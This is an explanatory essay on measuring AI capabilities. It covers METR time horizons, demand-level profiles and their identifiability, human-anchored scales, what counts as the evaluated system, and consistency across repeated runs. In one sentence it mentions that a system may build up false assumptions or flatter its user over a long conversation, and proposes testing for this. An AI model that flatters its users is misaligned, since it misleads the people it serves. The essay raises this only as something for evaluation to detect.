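An update published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

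The same update shows why a week-long time horizon doesn't apply to all week-long work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and neither has an answer that a program can check.

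### How accurate is the time horizon?

Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system, even though a fixed scale of minutes looks more objective than a set of written levels. Fithian studied this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. He used item response theory to estimate how hard the tasks were for AI, and a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time.

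Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could move a model through most of the 2-to-30-minute range. Population-level inference helps to check an individual-level scale here, because one model's results would rarely be enough to reveal this unevenness.

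The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the January 2026 version, says that METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such uncertainty matters.

METR's averages leave out people who failed, so a task that many professionals fail can look short if the few who succeed are quick. Accounting for the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger risk is that the people METR hired were all faster or all slower than typical professionals. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual difference between individuals would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's time horizon, which was 214 minutes in January, could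 then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to just over 8 hours.

The growth rate is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. A tenfold error would shift the trend by only 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the 7-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues originally found. The time horizon is therefore better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a particular model can handle a two-day job.

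A 50% time horizon also reflects a model's average success across tasks of similar length, and its success rate on most of those tasks can be far from 50%. METR runs each model six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's original time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

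Something other than human time must distinguish the tasks GPT-5 always completes from the ones it always fails, and rating the same tasks on several scales might identify it. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks belong to the third that GPT-5 reliably completes could use the model for those and ignore the 50% figure. Without that information, a long time horizon is a weak basis for leaving a model unsupervised. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% time horizon accurately.

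Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons grew exponentially there too, but they were often much longer or shorter than in software. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Do the results depend on anything besides the model?

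Zhou and colleagues say that the abilities they measure are completely independent of other tasks and AI systems. The claim about other AI systems is mostly right. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, a model's ability scores depend only on its own answers. The same is true of METR's time horizons once the human completion times are set. Both scales take their units from people rather than from other AI systems.

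Other systems had some influence on which questions ADeLe contains. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks on which leading models such as GPT-4 already scored above 75%. They also removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. They made these choices before anyone calculated a profile, so the choices don't cause older scores to change when new models arrive. But the same method would have produced a different set of questions if it had started with different models.

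The claim of independence from other tasks is too strong. The Llama example shows only that an ability doesn't depend on the number of questions at each level, because the extra questions are copies of the old ones. New level-5 questions might give different results.

One reason is that demands are correlated. The second question in the invented table needs level 3 in both science and logic, so it counts towards both curves, and a failure caused by poor logic lowers the estimate for science. For example, a model might get 80% of level-4 science questions right when they need little logic, but only 30% when they also need level-4 logic.

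| Share of level-4 science questions that also need level-4 logic | Success rate at level 4 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 90% | 35% |

The model's measured ability in science would probably be above 4 with the first set of questions and below 4 with the second, even though it knows the same amount of science in both cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the correlations between demands in their questions, and that the estimates may be less accurate when the questions are less pure. Most of the correlations were low or moderate, but two were above 0.8. Both involved learning and abstraction, so that ability is especially hard to separate from the others.

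Another problem is that the top level of the scale, 5+, includes everything from very hard questions to ones that almost nobody could answer. If an evaluator replaced the current questions at this level with much harder ones, the new questions would still be labelled 5+, but models would fail more of them and their measured abilities would fall.

Abilities above 5 are also extrapolations, since there are no questions at level 6 or 7. The best of the 15 models still had success rates well above zero at level 5. If a model gets nearly everything right, its curve has to fall somewhere between level 5 and the imaginary failure at level 20, and the questions provide little evidence about where. This matters more for the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than the 15 tested. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales need higher levels and more hard questions.

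METR's results show how much a change of tasks can matter in practice. For the January 2026 version, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised some of the old ones. It then estimated several existing models again, as METR reports:

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
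| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Some of this was random variation between runs, and a small part came from new testing software. The estimates are also imprecise. The new 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and most of the new values fall within the old intervals. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulties. The changes also affected comparisons between models. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones.

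## What can one system's answers not settle?

One system's answers can show how likely it is to solve various items, but they can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale used to express its capabilities. If the items always require several capabilities together, the answers may also not show which of those capabilities caused the system's failures.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could in principle single out one value for it. More answers give a more precise estimate of an identifiable quantity, but they don't help with one that isn't.

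Prunty and colleagues had to deal with both problems when they profiled six language models in August 2026, using 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated each item from 0 to 5 on 18 capabilities, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They used a measurement layout to infer the models' capabilities from their right and wrong answers.

### Combining several demands

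The layout starts from the margin between each capability and the item's demand for it:

$$m_j = c_j - \lambda D_j$$

Here c is the system's capability, D is the demand level, and λ is the slope, which sets how much harder each level is than the one below. Prunty and colleagues fixed the slope at 1, so each extra level of demand uses up one unit of capability. A capability that the item doesn't need drops out of the calculation.

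The layout combines the margins with a *soft minimum*, a kind of average that gives most weight to the lowest values:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\tau m_j}\right), \qquad P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The item has n demands. The intercept, α, raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. The parameter τ sets how much the lowest margin dominates. When τ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins equally, so the demands are compensatory. When τ is very large, only the lowest margin counts.

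Suppose a system has a capability of 3 in language and 2 in planning, and an item demands level 2 in language and level 3 in planning. The margins are 1 and −1. With an intercept of 0, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average (τ close to 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Soft minimum (τ = 1) | −0.43 | 39% |
| Weakest margin only (τ very large) | −1 | 27% |

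Prunty and colleagues used τ = 1.

### A change that no answer could reveal

Now raise both capabilities by 1 and lower the intercept by 1. The margins become 2 and 0, and their soft minimum is 0.57. Adding the new intercept of −1 brings this back to −0.43, so the chance of success is still 39%. The same happens for any amount k:

$$(\alpha - k) - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{-\tau (m_j + k)}\right) = (\alpha - k) + k - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{-\tau m_j}\right) = z$$

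Every term in the sum contains the factor e^(−τk). Moving this factor outside the logarithm gives exactly +k, which cancels the change in the intercept. No number of additional answers would therefore distinguish a capable system with a low intercept from a less capable one with a high intercept.

The system's behaviour is just as predictable after this change. On an item with a single demand, the system has a 50% chance of success when the demand equals c + α, and the change doesn't affect that sum. An evaluator could set the intercept to 0, and the capability would then be the demand level at which the system solves half the items. The problem arises when someone compares capabilities across systems without the intercept. Prunty and colleagues do this when they judge how well systems suit a job, because their suitability score is a weighted average of capabilities alone.

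### Twenty agents with known profiles

To find out how much this matters, Prunty and colleagues invented 20 agents, simulated their answers to every item, and tried to recover their profiles from the answers. They did this once with a separate intercept for each agent and once with a single intercept for all.

| What the researchers tried to recover | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
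| Shape of the profile (correlation with the truth) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level (correlation with the truth) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of agents by suitability for work (correlation with the truth) | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of agents in the right order of suitability | 53% | 90% |

An agent's overall level is its average capability, and its shape is how far each capability lies above or below that average. With separate intercepts, the method could show that an agent was better at language than at planning, but it was almost useless for determining which of two agents was more capable.

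The levels were so poor because the prior made each capability likely to be near 3. An agent's answers could provide no evidence against this for its average, so the method pulled every agent's average towards 3 and attributed the real differences between agents to their intercepts.

In their test, Prunty and colleagues used the same formulas to produce the answers and to analyse them. All 20 agents had the same intercept, a slope of 1 and demands that combined through a soft minimum, as the analysis assumed. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether real language models follow these rules. Burden and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, because some of their synthetic agents depended on features missing from the layout.

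### Six language models

For the real models, Prunty and colleagues used a shared intercept. These are some of their estimates:

| Model | Items solved | Average capability | Semantic memory | Language | Planning and simulation | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 3.70 | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 3.38 | 6.12 | 4.96 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
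| o4-mini | 62% | 2.88 | 6.34 | 2.90 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 2.75 | 6.17 | 2.22 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 2.79 | 5.73 | 4.93 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.58 | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

The two best models hardly differ from o4-mini in semantic memory (memory for facts), but they are well ahead in planning and in combining information. Prunty and colleagues describe the six profiles as remarkably similar in shape. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. It solved the fewest items and has far worse semantic memory than the others, but it has the best object permanence.

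The average of a model's profile can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher average than GPT-5-nano but solved fewer items. A soft minimum penalises uneven profiles, so GPT-4o-mini's strength in language can't make up for its planning score near 0 on items that need both.

We also can't conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle level-6 demands on semantic memory, because the rubric stops at 5 and the intercept also affects the result. Its scores of 6.25 and 0.27 don't prove that it is better at remembering facts than at keeping track of objects either. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level on one capability is as demanding as the same level on another, so it is safer to compare different systems on the same capability than one system across capabilities.

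The average over all six models and eight capabilities is 3.01, almost exactly the value the prior assumed, because the prior sets the zero point of the scale, much as convention sets the average IQ to 100. Sharing the intercept fixes only the differences between models. If we raised the capabilities of all six models by k and lowered the shared intercept by k, every prediction would again stay the same. Six much weaker models would probably also have averaged about 3.

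The correlation of 0.98 in the recovery test couldn't have revealed this, since a correlation doesn't change if every estimate is one unit too high. Prunty and colleagues therefore warn readers not to compare overall levels between groups of systems analysed separately. In this respect, their individual-level method is partly population-level.

### Gaps that better items could close

No set of items can remove the ambiguity between capability and intercept, but some other gaps come from the items. Hard items tend to demand many capabilities at once. Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities because the two AI raters didn't agree on them, and found that the demands for many of the other 16 rose and fell together, so they merged the 16 into eight dimensions. One of these combines planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning.

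Because planning and navigation were merged into one capability, a system that plans well but gets lost easily would get one middling score. The researchers point out that the merged capabilities may differ in nature and only occur together in these benchmarks. An evaluator could separate them again with navigation items that need no planning and planning items that need no navigation. Even after merging, the eight estimates for each real model contained only about as much information as five independent estimates, compared with 6.7 for the synthetic agents.

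The slope causes a different difficulty. Suppose a system solves 73% of items at level 1 and 27% at level 3. A logistic curve through these points has log-odds of 2 − D, but a model might include a weight, κ (kappa), for how strongly success depends on the capability:

$$\text{log-odds} = \kappa(c - \lambda D)$$

A weight of 1, a capability of 2 and a slope of 1 give 2 − D, and so do a weight of 2, a capability of 1 and a slope of 0.5. The system's answers show how quickly its success falls as D rises, but not whether its capability is 1 or 2. Prunty and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing both the weight and the slope at 1 for every capability.

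They add that, with one system, a separate slope for each capability would be impossible to distinguish from the capability itself. That is strictly true only if all the items are at the same level. When items cover several levels, one system's results can reveal a slope, as they do in METR's method. In practice, though, the range is often narrow. All 19,535 items demand some language ability, and 97% of them are at level 1 or 2. If a system solves 73% of level-2 items, its capability could be 3 with a slope of 1, or 2.5 with a slope of 2. The first pair predicts 27% success at level 4 and the second predicts 5%, so results on harder language items would show which pair fits better.

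An evaluator could also use suitable items to find out whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. In the earlier example, the rules predicted success rates of 50%, 39% and 27%, so a few hundred similar items would distinguish them if the evaluator already knew the system's language and planning levels from simpler items. Prunty and colleagues instead chose their rule by looking for the value of τ that made simulated profiles easiest to recover. With plain averaging, the correlation between true and estimated capability was only 0.61 for information integration and 0.67 for language, because almost every item demands both. With τ = 1, these correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.90. A rule that makes profiles easy to recover can still be wrong for real tasks, and the researchers left that question to future work.

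### Choosing an anchor

One system's answers can't determine the zero and unit of the capability scale, so the evaluator has to get them from somewhere else, most simply from a written rubric. If the intercept and slope are fixed in advance, a capability of 3 means a 50% chance of success on items that the rubric puts at level 3, and this meaning stays the same when new systems are tested.

The scale depends on how raters apply the rubric. GPT-4o's ratings for cognitive flexibility differed from Gemini's by 0.85 levels on average and tended to be higher. Replacing one rater with the other would change every system's score. Prunty and colleagues averaged the two ratings, which reduces the influence of either rater but doesn't show which was right.

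Anchoring to other AI systems avoids the need to agree on what the levels mean, but the anchor moves as systems improve. Romero and colleagues use the world's human population instead, which changes much more slowly. On their scale, the level of an item depends on the share of people, p, who would solve it:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base, B, is 10, an item that 10% of people would solve is at level 1, and one that 1% would solve is at level 2.

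Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from published results, such as those for 15-year-olds in the international PISA tests and for British adults aged 40 to 69. They showed language models each question, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly. In one PISA question, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right.

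To check the method, the researchers had language models predict a whole sample's success rates from those of one subgroup. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's unadjusted rates were used. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, so the language models seem to have made the ordering of the items worse. Going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a bigger step, and there are no true rates to check it against.

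The results nevertheless suggest that the ADeLe scales are far from equal in human terms. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb was that each level is ten times rarer than the one before. Romero and colleagues estimated the base separately for each scale:

| Scale | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | About 33,000 times |
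| Attention | 17 | About 4,900 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130 times |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Hardly at all |

A base of 1 means that the levels hardly match what people find difficult. On the social cognition scale, higher levels came out slightly easier, probably because there were few items at levels 3 and 4. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but differences this large make it risky to compare a model's level in knowledge with its level in attention until the scales are adjusted.

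The choice of population matters too. Romero and colleagues note that AI may reach "human level" on this scale more easily than it would match healthy, educated adults, because the world population includes babies and people with dementia. They also warn that the language models they used for the estimates have Western biases.

### Are people hidden in the other scales?

Rubrics and human times refer to a human population less explicitly. When Prunty and colleagues wrote their rubrics, they thought of level 1 as something most adults could do and level 5 as something only a small minority could, but they don't claim that the levels match fixed proportions.

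METR's scale depends on which people METR timed. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the professionals it hired when both did tasks from METR's code. A 2-hour task for the professionals would be a 12-minute task for the engineers. Lewis concludes that a task's duration can only be defined relative to particular people.

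Romero and colleagues answer the objection that measuring people on a scale derived from people is circular. They say we could take the average human foot as a unit of length, then use it to measure individual feet and later other objects. The unit would be arbitrary but usable. This is a good defence of human units, and it applies to METR's units as well.

A human unit also makes results easier to understand. Fithian compares METR's approach to the Lexile framework, which links an abstract measure of reading ability to something outside the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such link, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its values harder to interpret.

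The foot analogy is limited because feet and tables have length in the same sense, whereas it is uncertain whether people and language models have, say, "level-3 reasoning" in the same sense. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same items when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that pattern-completion tests were easier for people when presented as images and easier for models when presented as text, so we can't assume that the same items will be hard for both.

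Difficulty doesn't have to come from test-takers at all. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calculates it from the shortest explanation of the answer. The test-taker has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of an item is

$$\text{difficulty} = \min_{\text{rules}} \left[\text{bits to state the rule} + \log_2(\text{steps to carry it out})\right]$$

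A fixed reference model supplies both numbers. If, given the sequence, the model assigns the wording of the rule a probability of 1 in 1,024, stating the rule takes 10 bits. If it then generates 64 tokens (pieces of text) to work out the continuation, this adds 6 bits, for a total of 16. Each further bit doubles the search a general method would need to find the rule.

Calculating difficulty in bits with a reference model gives the scale a zero and a unit before anyone takes the test, and it can produce items too hard for any current system. Hernández-Orallo used a reference model with 14 billion parameters and tested 12 language models. Their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. But a different reference model would give different numbers of bits, and the test covers only the ability to find patterns. The method also still depends on people, because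 the reference model was trained on human writing. Hernández-Orallo considers that an advantage, because earlier tests of this kind left out everything that people know.

### Does each unit represent the same amount?

Lewis's more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. We need a capability scale with the same property to say that AI is speeding up or slowing down, but Lewis argues that the units come from the curve researchers choose.

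Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. If a logistic curve relates capability to score, the capability gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second. If a straight line does, it is about 1.7 times as large. In Ho and colleagues' data, a line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve, so the scores weren't enough to choose between them.

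The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised psychometric models for assuming that abilities are quantities without showing it. Followers of Rasch can reply that each unit on their scale multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item. Lewis accepts this, but says that the scale then measures strength at answering maths questions, which may not rise in step with strength at maths. Mokken scaling avoids the dispute by ranking test-takers without using units. It assumes only that more able test-takers do better on every item.

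Michell also noticed that a test would lose its units if its items became perfectly precise. If every item had a sharp threshold, so that everyone above it always passed and everyone below it always failed, the answers would rank test-takers but provide no information about the distances between them. The high jump avoids this problem because a tape measure gives the height of the bar. Individual-level inference can avoid it in the same way, but only if its demand scale already has equal units. Prunty and colleagues assume that it does, since their slope makes each level 2.72 times as difficult as the one below.

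Even a scale with obvious units can be a poor measure of capability. Lewis uses figures that give Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, the step between the two would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, which is much more believable. But the minutes don't show whether capability grows in proportion to minutes or to doublings.

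A reader replied to Lewis that temperature has the same problem. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers force them to, and scientists settled on scales that were useful for prediction. Lewis partly agrees, and thinks AI researchers may be in the same position as the inventors of early thermometers. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists, since AI systems don't get tired and can be reset. But they have few equivalents to the reliable fixed points that physicists had, such as freezing and boiling water.

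How much equal units matter depends on the claim. If a system passes nearly everything at level 2 and fails nearly everything at level 4, that remains true however the levels are spaced, so a buyer whose work is at level 2 doesn't need equal units. Claims about the pace of progress do need them, as does any formula that trades one capability off against another. The soft minimum is such a formula, because it treats a shortfall of one level in language as equal to a shortfall of one level in planning. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the mathematical tools of reliability engineering require measurements with a known type of scale, so applying them to capability levels may assume more than the levels support.

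### Borrowing from other systems

Answers from a group of systems can settle some questions that one system's answers can't. A *hierarchical model* uses all the systems' answers together to estimate the slopes, weights and intercept, and it also estimates a separate profile for each system. It assumes that the profiles come from a common distribution, which it also estimates. Prunty and colleagues suggest this as the next step for their own method but haven't tried it.

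One system's answers can't separate the weight κ from the capability, but answers from many systems would let us estimate κ. If we set the standard deviation of the capability across systems to 1, κ is the difference in log-odds between two systems one standard deviation apart.

*A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) demonstrates the general principle with simulated growth curves. Each individual's growth depended on two rates that its own data could not separate. Estimates of the average rates were poor with five individuals but more accurate with 50 and 200. The method needs an assumption about how the rates vary between individuals, and a wrong one could give a wrong answer.

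A hierarchical model combines each system's own results with the group average. Suppose the estimate of a system's language capability from its answers alone is 5, with a standard deviation of 1, while systems in general average 3, also with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is 4. If more answers reduce the first standard deviation to 0.5, the combined estimate rises to 4.6, because the system's own results now get more weight.

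This makes estimates more stable when a system has answered few items, but it can understate how unusual a new system is. The group also has to be large and varied. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents in a game engine, applies a hierarchical version of item response theory to 13 models from four families, including Claude and GPT. Models in the same family were so alike that about 76% of the variation in ability lay between families, even in an analysis that ignored family membership. By a standard formula, 13 models this closely related provide about as much information on the average model as five unrelated ones would, which is very little for estimating a slope and a weight for each of eight capabilities.

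Even a large group of systems wouldn't supply a zero point for the scale, but an evaluator could set one with a rubric or a human sample. The evaluator could estimate the slopes and weights once from a large group, then hold these and the zero point constant while profiling each new system from its own answers. Adding new systems would then not change earlier profiles. A new kind of system might not share the old slopes, however. If its success fell much faster with rising demands than the model predicted, the evaluator could detect the mismatch from that system's answers alone, as long as the items covered enough levels of demand.

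## What counts as one individual when the subject is an AI system?

To profile a system from its answers, an evaluator has to know which answers came from that system. This was easy with Kanzi the bonobo, who had one body and one history. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, give them different tools and instructions, and later replace the model without renaming the product.

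### Five possible subjects

A name such as "Claude" or "Gemini" can refer to several things, and a test result supports a different claim about each.

| Subject | What it includes | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The values learned in training | Claims about any system built on them, if the result holds across set-ups |
| Deployed system | The weights, instructions, tools and settings | Predictions for users with the same set-up |
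| Conversation | The deployed system and everything in the exchange so far | Predictions about the rest of that conversation |
| Team of agents | Several agents and their way of sharing work | Claims about the team, but not about its members |
| Product | Whichever version the company is running | Claims about the tested version, until the next update |

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture. They treat everything else, such as the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where a person takes a test. They call this choice largely conventional. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model.

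Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that no choice of subject is right for every purpose, but evaluators must state which one they mean. They compare a model behind a safety filter to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, even if the glass and box together are not. A customer of the filtered product needs a test of the model and filter together, while someone worried about theft of the weights needs a test of the model alone.

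A single conversation can have abilities that the weights lack. In the transitive inference experiment described earlier, GPT-4o learned from feedback which of two neighbouring words to choose, but a new session would have had to learn the pairs again. A system may also get worse over a long conversation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that evaluators should check whether a system builds up false assumptions or flatters its user more as an exchange goes on. Tests made of separate questions can't show this.

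A team of agents can perform much better or much worse than its members. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, and a program can recognise the right answer. The team then has a 97% chance of success, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is 0.97. But if the problem has ten parts and each agent independently gets its own part right 90% of the time, the team will solve the whole problem only 35% of the time.

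Some teams include people. In an *uplift* study, people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer system, with help from an AI system. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result may depend more on the people's skill and motivation than on the AI. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create it alone.

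Updates can make a product's name misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its main results because requests for that model had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Harding and Sharadin mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a programming task after an update. Only the formatting of its code had changed, and the scoring method couldn't handle the new format.

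### Same weights, different results

An AI agent's *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software that gives it tools, manages its context and turns its outputs into actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. A company that planned to use Claude Code but saw only the lower score would underestimate the system.

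Changing the scaffold may affect a model's token use more than its score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same with all three.

Small tests can make scaffolds look more important than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points. That was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and chance could account for about two of them.

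Scaffolds can also affect which model looks best. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. They scored the reliability of each benchmark's rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between systems. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models.

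The reason is that some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{match}}/s}$$

where the first variance comes from lasting differences between models, the second comes from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.67 and eight give 0.89. Adding tasks can't raise either figure. In practice, Hardy and colleagues found that even infinitely many tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. Most of their data came from nine benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds.

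Other evidence is more favourable to rankings. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga with 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. Whether rankings stay stable probably depends on the benchmark, since agreement between scaffolds in Hardy and colleagues' data ranged from 0.15 to 0.85.

The same problem affects a profile of one model. If all the answers came through one scaffold, the profile describes the model and scaffold together. An evaluator who wants to attribute the profile to the model's weights has to repeat the test with other scaffolds.

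### Asking again without memory

AI systems are easier to study than animals in one important way, because a researcher can repeat an item in a new session and the model won't remember its last attempt. Test theorists could only imagine doing this with people. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld described asking a Mr Brown whether he was in favour of the United Nations, washing his brain, and asking him again, many times. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick used the example in their 1968 textbook on mental tests to explain a person's *true score*, the average over all such repetitions.

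As long as the product doesn't store memories or files between sessions, an evaluator can use repeated attempts to separate three sources of variation:

- *Variation between runs* is how much the results differ when the same system gets exactly the same text again.
- *Variation between wordings* is how much they differ when the phrasing changes but the question and its demands don't.
- *Variation between items* is how much they differ across separate questions with the same demands.

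Here are some invented results with ten runs for each wording:

| Item | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The overall score is 67%, but the failures on items B and C call for different responses. If the user can recognise a right answer, asking again would often help with C. The user would have to rephrase the second wording of B, because repeating it would never help.

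The evaluator couldn't tell these cases apart by running one wording once. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against diagnosing a weakness from a single failed item, because the failure may come from chance, an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading the answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, making 544 in all. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models.

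If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a question six times, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all right is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five and 7% for four. The main score, which measures consistency, multiplies these chances across the four questions in a family, so it is the probability that all 16 answers are right. A model that answers three questions perfectly and misses the fourth once in six runs has a single-try accuracy of 96% for the family, but a consistency score of 33%.

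The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and an average of 86% on the main score. These are some of the results:

| Model and reasoning effort | Single try | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
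| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 96.9% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 35.3% |

At extra-high effort, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always gets the same result when asked the same question again. It fails about 2% of the questions nearly every time, so running four copies as a team would gain almost nothing. Less reasoning at low effort makes it less consistent. Its chance of getting all four attempts right falls by 7 points, while its chance of getting at least one right is unchanged.

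The effort setting can also change the shape of a capability profile. When Kelly and colleagues lowered it for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A profile of this model therefore needs to include the effort setting.

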